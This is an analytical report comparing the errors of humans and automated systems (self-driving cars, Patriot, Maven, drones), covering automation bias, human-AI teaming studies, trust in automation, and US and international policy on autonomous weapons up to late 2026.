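A good machine can make far fewer errors than people in familiar conditions. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark on city streets. But a machine's performance can fall sharply in new conditions. Maven's accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% or lower in the Philippines. People probably lose less accuracy because they can draw on general knowledge. All 13 crews the BEA studied kept control of their aircraft after losing their speed readings, apparently without using the official procedure. However, the published accuracy of Maven's human analysts, 84%, is a single overall figure, so it is unclear how well they would have done on the images from the Philippines.

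Copies of a program also repeat one another's mistakes. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. Suppose that *n* cars meet an unusual condition and each has a probability *p* of making an error. The expected number of errors is *np*, whether or not the cars share faults, but the variance is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two cars' errors. With 1,000 cars and a 1% chance of error, the average is ten. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 20 errors would be very unlikely. With a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to about 32. With a correlation of 1, either every car makes the error or none does.

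People's errors are correlated too, though usually less strongly. Armies standardise training so that soldiers will behave alike, and the Patriot crews had all practised the same drills. But people still vary, which can be useful. While the crew of the *Vincennes* tracked what they thought was an F-14, two men on the *Sides* thought the same aircraft was a pilgrim flight.

Automated systems often give little indication that they are uncertain. Larwood and colleagues write that techniques for measuring uncertainty are routinely absent from AI systems, and Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI weapons to handle uncertainty as poorly as self-driving cars do. Sometimes a system produces evidence of its uncertainty that its designers have not used. At Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which was good evidence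 that the classification was unreliable, but the software did not alert the operator. A person who was that unsure might have slowed down or asked a colleague. People can also be confident and wrong, like the coordinator on the *Vincennes* who yelled that the aircraft was descending when it was not.

Machine errors tend to leave less time for correction. The Patriot launcher fired as soon as somebody made it ready. Controls can also delay a correction. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reports that pilots of the Predator drone needed about seven seconds to switch off its autopilot because they had to go through four menus, and they could not override it with the flight controls in the meantime. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, a Predator travels about 250 metres in seven seconds. Fast reactions can also make a machine safer. Waymo estimates that an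 attentive human driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at more than twice the speed its car did.

Engineers can correct a machine error in every copy at once, whereas operators have to learn one at a time, and organisations must train replacements for those who leave. But Waymo's school-bus violations and Patriot's misclassifications both continued after attempts to fix them. Cummings argues that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults, and that testing AI weapons only in simulation could be catastrophic.

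### When operator and machine make the same mistake

An operator can catch a machine's errors only by being right in the cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose that a machine misjudges 10% of targets and an operator working alone misjudges 20%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2% of targets. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*mh* + *ρ*√[*m*(1 − *m*)*h*(1 − *h*)]

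where *m* is the machine's error rate and *h* is the operator's. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 8%. The operator still misjudges 20% of targets overall, but now catches only 20% of the machine's errors instead of 80%. A test of the operator alone would not reveal the difference.

Operators and machines often make the same mistake because they use the same evidence, such as the dead transponder in the Patriot case or the old label at Minab. Operators may also see the machine's answer before they form their own view, or stop looking because they expect the machine to alert them when something is wrong.

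### Skitka's experiments with an automated aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

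Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the map and gauges were always correct. The flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, which the map or gauges contradicted, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

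The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but about two fewer on the events it missed and about four fewer on those where its instructions were wrong. The 3% figure makes performance look somewhat better than it was, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

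The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Warning operators that a machine can fail is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check it.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling the students that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them notice unannounced events.

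Participants missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If the two members of a pair missed events independently at that rate, both would miss only about 10% of them. An experiment of this size would probably have detected that difference. However, both members watched the same display, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve. A second person with other evidence and no other task might have helped more.

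Experienced pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

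### Pairs compared with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

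| Results included | Compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | Better of the two | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | Better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | Better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
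| Creating open-ended content | Better of the two | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI's help than alone. But measured performance would usually have been higher if either the people or the AI, whichever was better, had done the whole task. People and AI together outperformed both when the people were better than the AI. They also seemed to do so on tasks such as writing text or making images, though that gain, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

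In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 69% with the AI.

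A rough calculation shows that the hotel pairs went wrong in settling disagreements between the person and the AI. It assumes that each task had only two possible answers and that the errors of people and AI were independent. People and the AI would then disagree on 48% of the reviews. Always following the AI would settle 69% of those disagreements correctly, but people settled only about 60% correctly. On the bird photographs, people settled about 86% of disagreements correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

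Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But the experiments varied greatly, and very few were like air defence or driving. Such displays could still help in a particular system, especially if the confidence figures were well calibrated.

The dependence on whether the human or the machine is better also creates a problem for supervisors of automated systems, because a good machine may be better than its supervisor inside the operating envelope and worse outside it.

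These experiments predate today's AI systems. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks and the same pattern holds, losses would occur in more human-machine pairs.

### When a supervisor lowers the error rate

The joint-error formula helps explain this pattern. It implies that a supervisor with a catch rate *c* and an override rate *o* lowers the error rate only when the machine's own error rate is above *o*/(*c* + *o*).

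Suppose a supervisor always ignores the machine and is wrong with probability *h*. In a choice between two answers, with independent errors, *c* is 1 − *h* and *o* is *h*, so the threshold is *h*. This supervisor helps only if they are better at the task than the machine, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that losses changed to gains at this same point. Supervisors who are worse than the machine can improve on it only by overriding it selectively, when they have good evidence that it is wrong.

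In Skitka's first experiment, the aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. The students caught 47% of its errors and responded wrongly to 5.6% of the events it had right, so they could lower the error rate only if the aid was wrong on more than 10.7% of events. They therefore improved on the aid slightly, from 12% to 11.3%. If the aid had been wrong on only 5% of events, the same students would have raised the error rate to 8%. By the same calculation, the experts in the *EduPanel* experiment of 2026 could have improved only on an AI judge that was wrong at least 19% of the time.

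*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks when the system is unlikely to fail, which fits the formula. But the formula gives every error the same weight. If missing a machine error does *K* times as much harm as overriding a correct output, the threshold falls to

*o*/(*Kc* + *o*)

If *K* is 20, supervisors with the students' rates would be worth having even for a machine that was wrong in only 0.6% of cases. This is a strong argument for requiring human approval before a weapon fires, even if approval reduces average accuracy. The argument is weaker for defence against ballistic missiles, because wrongly holding fire may lead to as many deaths as shooting down an aircraft, or more.

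An organisation could also divide the task, giving the machine only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues think this might have improved results on many of the decision tasks they reviewed. Only three of the 106 experiments tested a fixed division, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

### Why shares of "human error" mislead

Williams' review of American military drone accidents shows that the percentage caused by human error depends heavily on the machine. Accident statistics often give this percentage, but it does not by itself show whether people or machines are the greater danger.

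| Aircraft | Accidents | Share involving human factors | How it lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 21% | Automatically |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 28% | Pilot watches from outside |
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 47% | Pilot watches from outside |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 67% | Pilot watches through a camera |

The pilot who lands a Hunter or Pioneer stands within sight of it and steers with a hand controller. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, left and right are reversed. Landing errors made up 47% of the Hunter's human-factor accidents and 68% of the Pioneer's. The Shadow's pilots could not make these errors because it lands automatically, but its landing system failed in six of its 24 accidents. Adding those six to the Shadow's five human-factor accidents would raise the human-factor share of all its accidents to as much as 46%, almost the same as the Hunter's share.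 Automation had moved some landing failures from the human category to the machine category. These figures don't show which landing method was safer, because they don't include the number of landings.

How accidents are coded can matter just as much. Williams found human factors in eight of 12 Predator accidents from 1999 to 2003, but he allowed an accident to have several causes. According to FlightGlobal, an Air Force study attributed 12 of 15 Predator crashes from 1997 to 2003 to mechanical failures, leaving at most 20% for human error. The two periods largely overlap, so most of the difference probably comes from counting only the main cause of each crash.

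The same Air Force study attributed 12 of the 15 most costly crashes from 2004 to 2006 to human factors, and concluded that the primary cause appeared to be shifting. But the human share can rise just because machinery becomes more reliable. If mechanical crashes fell from 12 to three and human ones stayed at three, the human share would rise from 20% to 50% even though pilots had not become worse. The Predator's overall mishap rate had fallen from its peak. Pilots may also have become less skilled, since Robert Herz, who co-wrote the study, told AP that the Air Force was sending them to war with the "bare minimum training", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

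Some accidents are hard to classify as either operator or machine error. In 2000 a Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone, was hovering at 500 feet when its altimeter read 2 feet, because someone had damaged its antennas while it was on the ground. When it received a command to land, it descended two feet and shut down its engine, as designed. The investigation attributed the crash to human error, but the false reading was also a machine error, and letting that reading shut down the engine was arguably a design error.

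The result also depends on how far back an investigator looks. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, re-examines a 2006 crash in Arizona that followed a display failure and a failed transfer of control between operators. It uses a classification system that covers organisations as well as crews, and finds many underlying errors that the NTSB's report had not addressed.

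The claim that drivers cause 94% of American road crashes has the same problems. It comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which analysed 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of them, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain, and warned that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

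Investigators normally assigned only one critical reason to each crash. If a driver took a badly designed bend too fast, the investigator could record the speed or the road, but not both. Investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly recorded visible faults such as worn tyres. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the figure to state legislators when arguing that there was no evidence that vehicle inspections helped. Streetsblog USA (2020) reported on a campaign to stop road-safety agencies using the figure. Its organiser, Leah Shahum, argued that the figure distracted the agencies from dangerous road design and high speed limits.

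Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them would not prevent that many, because the machines would make errors of their own. If driverless cars avoided every crash in which the driver was the critical reason, but caused half as many new ones, total crashes would fall by 47%. The only way to find the actual reduction is to compare crashes per mile for human drivers and driverless cars, as Waymo and the insurers' researchers did.

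## What failures do to trust and to the adoption of autonomy

Error rates alone do not determine whether people are willing to use a machine. Cruise closed its taxi business after a single crash and a misleading account of it, while the Army kept trusting Patriot for years after tests showed that the system misclassified aircraft.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a machine. It is justified if the machine performs well enough in the conditions at hand. Overuse is relying on a machine that does worse than the alternative, and refusal is rejecting one that does better. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation*.

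A single error should lower trust, but how much depends on the conditions in which it happened. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a failure rate, divides the number of errors plus one by the number of trials plus two. After 60 correct answers, it gives 1.6%. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate doubles to 3.2%, and a person who errs 20% of the time should still use the machine. But suppose the wrong answer came the first time it snowed. With one error in one trial in snow, the same rule gives 67%. The user then has good reason to stop relying on the machine in snow, but little reason to stop on clear days.

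### People who saw an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. Participants predicted either the success of business students from their applications or the rank of US states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some had seen how the model did in practice rounds, some how the person did, and others both or neither.

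People's forecasts for the students contained 15–29% more error than the model's, and their forecasts for the airline passengers contained 90–97% more. Yet participants forgave people's mistakes more easily than the model's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the person.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a partial remedy. In one experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust them a little. Limiting the adjustments also limited how much people could worsen the forecasts. A weapon's operator can usually choose only whether to fire, so this remedy may not carry over.

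These results seem to contradict Skitka's experiments, in which students followed 65% of an aid's wrong instructions. A likely reason is that Dietvorst's participants learned the right answers, so they could see every miss, while students who obeyed a wrong instruction often didn't know it was wrong. Patriot's history fits this explanation. The Army remained confident in the system after its doubtful interceptions in 1991, but nobody could overlook the two allied aircraft it shot down in 2003.

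People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it, but the relationship is not linear. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

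If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could take them from refusing to use it to relying on it too much. But the experiment did not assign knowledge at random, so it cannot show that teaching people about AI would change how much they rely on it. The respondents were also members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

Officers may support a system they do not trust. *AI and the future of warfare* (Lushenko, 2023), which draws on a survey of students at two American war colleges, calls this a trust paradox. An armed force can therefore buy a system with its officers' approval and still find that they hesitate to use it.

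### Blame when both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) examined how people assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, human or machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

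Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested that national rules might be needed instead. The Key Largo jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but he had been reaching for his phone. It is impossible to tell from one verdict whether a jury was biased or just weighing the facts. The experiment has the advantage that it varied only who made the mistake.

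If people blame the operator for a failure that the machine helped cause, the machine can keep its reputation. That may speed up adoption while leaving the fault uncorrected.

### How much safer than people?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* They asked one group whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable for human-driven cars, and the other group whether it was acceptable for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for respondents to tolerate them as readily. Half of the respondents hoped for about one hundredth of the current traffic risk.

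Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe, so on that measure they would pass the lower threshold. The higher one is practically untestable. By the rule of three, showing a death rate 100 times below the 2013 American rate would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 130 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026. Even showing a rate five times below it would take more than six years.

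*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants. It attributes such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. A driver who thinks she crashes half as often as the average person would see a car that is 20% safer than average as a step down. She may be right about her own driving, but most drivers cannot be far better than the typical one.

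In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the introduction of driverless cars and found that deploying them when they are slightly safer than the average driver usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The calculation is sound if the cars really are safer and the public keeps using them, but a serious early failure could lead people to give them up.

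American surveys suggest that one failure may matter less than this implies. The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks roughly 1,000 people each year about riding in a self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Public fear rose most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and barely changed in the next survey. Regulators and General Motors, which had the power to end the service, reacted much more strongly than the public did.

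### The US Navy's uncrewed boats

In July 2025 one of the Navy's uncrewed boats stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, leapt over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, reported that August that Saronic and BlackSea had made the boats. In a test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea.

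A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both accidents. One problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from an outside supplier. This is partly a design error, because each product can work alone and still fail when connected to the other.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. It is unclear whether the contract resumed. The Navy continued to pursue the boats, and in December 2025 its secretary, John Phelan, disclosed a $392 million agreement with Saronic.

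Continuing was not necessarily overuse, because a test range is a good place to discover that two systems do not communicate properly. Cummings has argued for physical ranges where AI weapons can fail in this way. Whether the Navy's trust is now justified depends on whether engineers fixed the faults and repeated the tests with many boats at once, and on how often the boats failed in those repeat tests.

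The Pentagon has meanwhile sped up its wider effort. At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, led by a four-star officer. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The target for establishing it is the following October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, though support in Congress looks doubtful.

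### Would machines make fewer mistakes in war?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of a target. Arkin also expected robots to avoid scenario fulfillment, a human weakness he illustrated with the *Vincennes*.

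Arkin supported his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army's surgeon general. About 10% of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating civilians. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually behave better than these troops, not that they would be perfect.

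As a safeguard, he proposed an *ethical governor*, software that blocks an attack unless it satisfies constraints drawn from the laws of war. But a rule against attacking schools works only if the system correctly identifies a building as a school. At Minab, the database listed a school as a military site, and a governor relying on the same entry would have allowed the attack.

The argument about self-protection also supports remotely piloted weapons, whose operators are usually out of danger, so it favors taking people off the battlefield more than letting software choose targets. Freedom from fatigue is an advantage more specific to software, since remote pilots also get tired.

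Jamming provides a different argument for autonomy, because an operator who has lost the radio link cannot control a weapon at all. A drone that flies without a link also does not reveal its operator's location, as Hindustan Times notes. ARI considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, but notes that without the link nobody can stop a mistaken attack.

Jamming does not always make self-targeting necessary. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and networks in which drones relay one another's signals. Last-stage guidance lets a person choose the target before the link fails. Range and terrain limit these alternatives, so an army that wants to search for moving targets deep behind heavy jamming may have no good substitute for self-targeting.

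ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon can kill, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving targets by reflex. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers probably had more than five seconds but lacked independent evidence. Unless a commander waived it, the rule would effectively ban a drone without a link from killing, because no human could make the decision.

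ARI's other proposal may do more to reduce the errors themselves. It would have suppliers document their training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before the Pentagon signs a contract. A buyer could then see that a model had never been trained on snow, for example, before sending it to a snowy front.

### A Ranger's case for judgement

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws the opposite conclusion from his own mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. After twenty hours, radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in on the patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

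Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He believes autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In close combat, however, a child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such scenes from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He therefore thinks that more data and computing power will not give software judgement.

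This claim about what AI can ever do is hard to prove. More images of crouching children would not help if the images do not show what the child intends. But soldiers cannot see intentions either. They infer them from outward signs and general knowledge, and software that acquired enough of that knowledge might do the same. Researchers could test this by showing soldiers and software the same scenes and comparing their mistakes, but no such trial appears to be public.

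Ramos's own case complicates both sides' arguments. An experienced leader with good equipment used his judgement and got it wrong, as Arkin would expect of a tired man under fire. Yet all the information Ramos had supported the same conclusion, and a machine given that information might well have fired too. The air and sea are also less simple than he suggests, since the crews of the *Vincennes*, the Patriot batteries and the *Gettysburg* all fired at the wrong aircraft.

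He also discusses responsibility, which error rates do not measure. When he heard what had happened, he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. If software had chosen the target, several people would have shared that responsibility, and perhaps none would have felt it as he did.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence.

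Better models could thus meet Anthropic's objection but not Ramos's, because Ramos would still want a person to decide. Cummings agrees that generative AI, which produces text and images, is highly unsuitable for weapons, because its behaviour varies uncontrollably and it cannot reliably check itself. But she recommends strict testing and governance rather than a ban on AI weapons. We can learn little from either objection about a small program trained to recognise propane tanks, which has different weaknesses.

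The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses the armed forces could make of its product. A military has good reason to worry about this, because if a company can withdraw a tool during a war, soldiers may lose it when they need it most. But a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the developer may know more about its reliability than the customer does.

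The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and a US appeals court had upheld the decision by the start of October, according to C4ISRNET. In June, President Trump had signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess the memorandum, whose contract rule many people see as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

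The same policy requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires the systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, and the Air Force program that was right 25% of the time with a new sensor would have failed it.

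### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

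The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. When it announced the revision, the US Department of Defense said the aim was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. But Michael Horowitz, then the responsible official and later co-author of the nine-country experiment, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work.

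The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Maven is a planning tool, so the directive apparently does not apply to it, even though its recommendations can lead to an attack. A rule about the weapon would not have addressed the mistake at Minab, where people fired ordinary cruise missiles at a target from a list.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and said it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, quotes British doctrine as calling for "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. Commanders must decide how much control is enough whether the standard is "appropriate" or "meaningful", though "meaningful" sounds stricter.

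In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that points towards less human control over each decision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, which would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine the future.

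The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In October, Hindustan Times still described the directive by its existing definition and mentioned the order to update it, but no new version.

### Who will do the testing?

Trust in an automated system is justified only when test results support it, and the Pentagon has been cutting some of the staff who produce and check those results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees operational tests of major weapons to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's division for responsible AI were filled in February 2026.

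KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, which are nonbinding guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it was introduced. Without monitoring, the Pentagon might not notice that a model was operating in conditions absent from its training.

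Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. UA.News' *GAO* reports that the Pentagon as a whole had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its responsible-AI plan by April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage, but officials told the auditors they did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

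The June memorandum calls for more testing, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. Hegseth has also tried to shorten approvals through a September order on anti-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days. A military service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

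Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because troops without a defence may die while officials wait for a perfect test. The limit on repeated reviews is harder to judge. Retesting a weapon in the same conditions wastes time, but moving it from a desert base to a busy airport could make the earlier result irrelevant. The order protects against distribution shift only if officials treat such a move as a material change.

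### Geneva, November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, four months after the Zaporizhzhia strike. The talks ran over into the early hours of the 21st.

The members agreed that a group of government experts should develop an international instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the majority. Russia's procedural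 objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which summarised a report by The Guardian. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones, so a state at war can apparently want to develop these weapons and still favour limits on them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly,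 where no state has a veto. Some observers therefore suggest moving the talks outside the convention. That could produce a stronger treaty sooner, but the states that build the most advanced weapons might not join it.

A treaty that banned self-targeting but allowed last-stage guidance would also be hard to enforce. The two kinds of drone may differ only in their software, so inspectors would need to examine it, and as Hindustan Times points out, they might be able to do so only after finding the wreckage. At Zaporizhzhia, specialists could read the code because it was unencrypted. Existing export controls would not help much, since the two main international regimes for missiles and dual-use goods do not cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.
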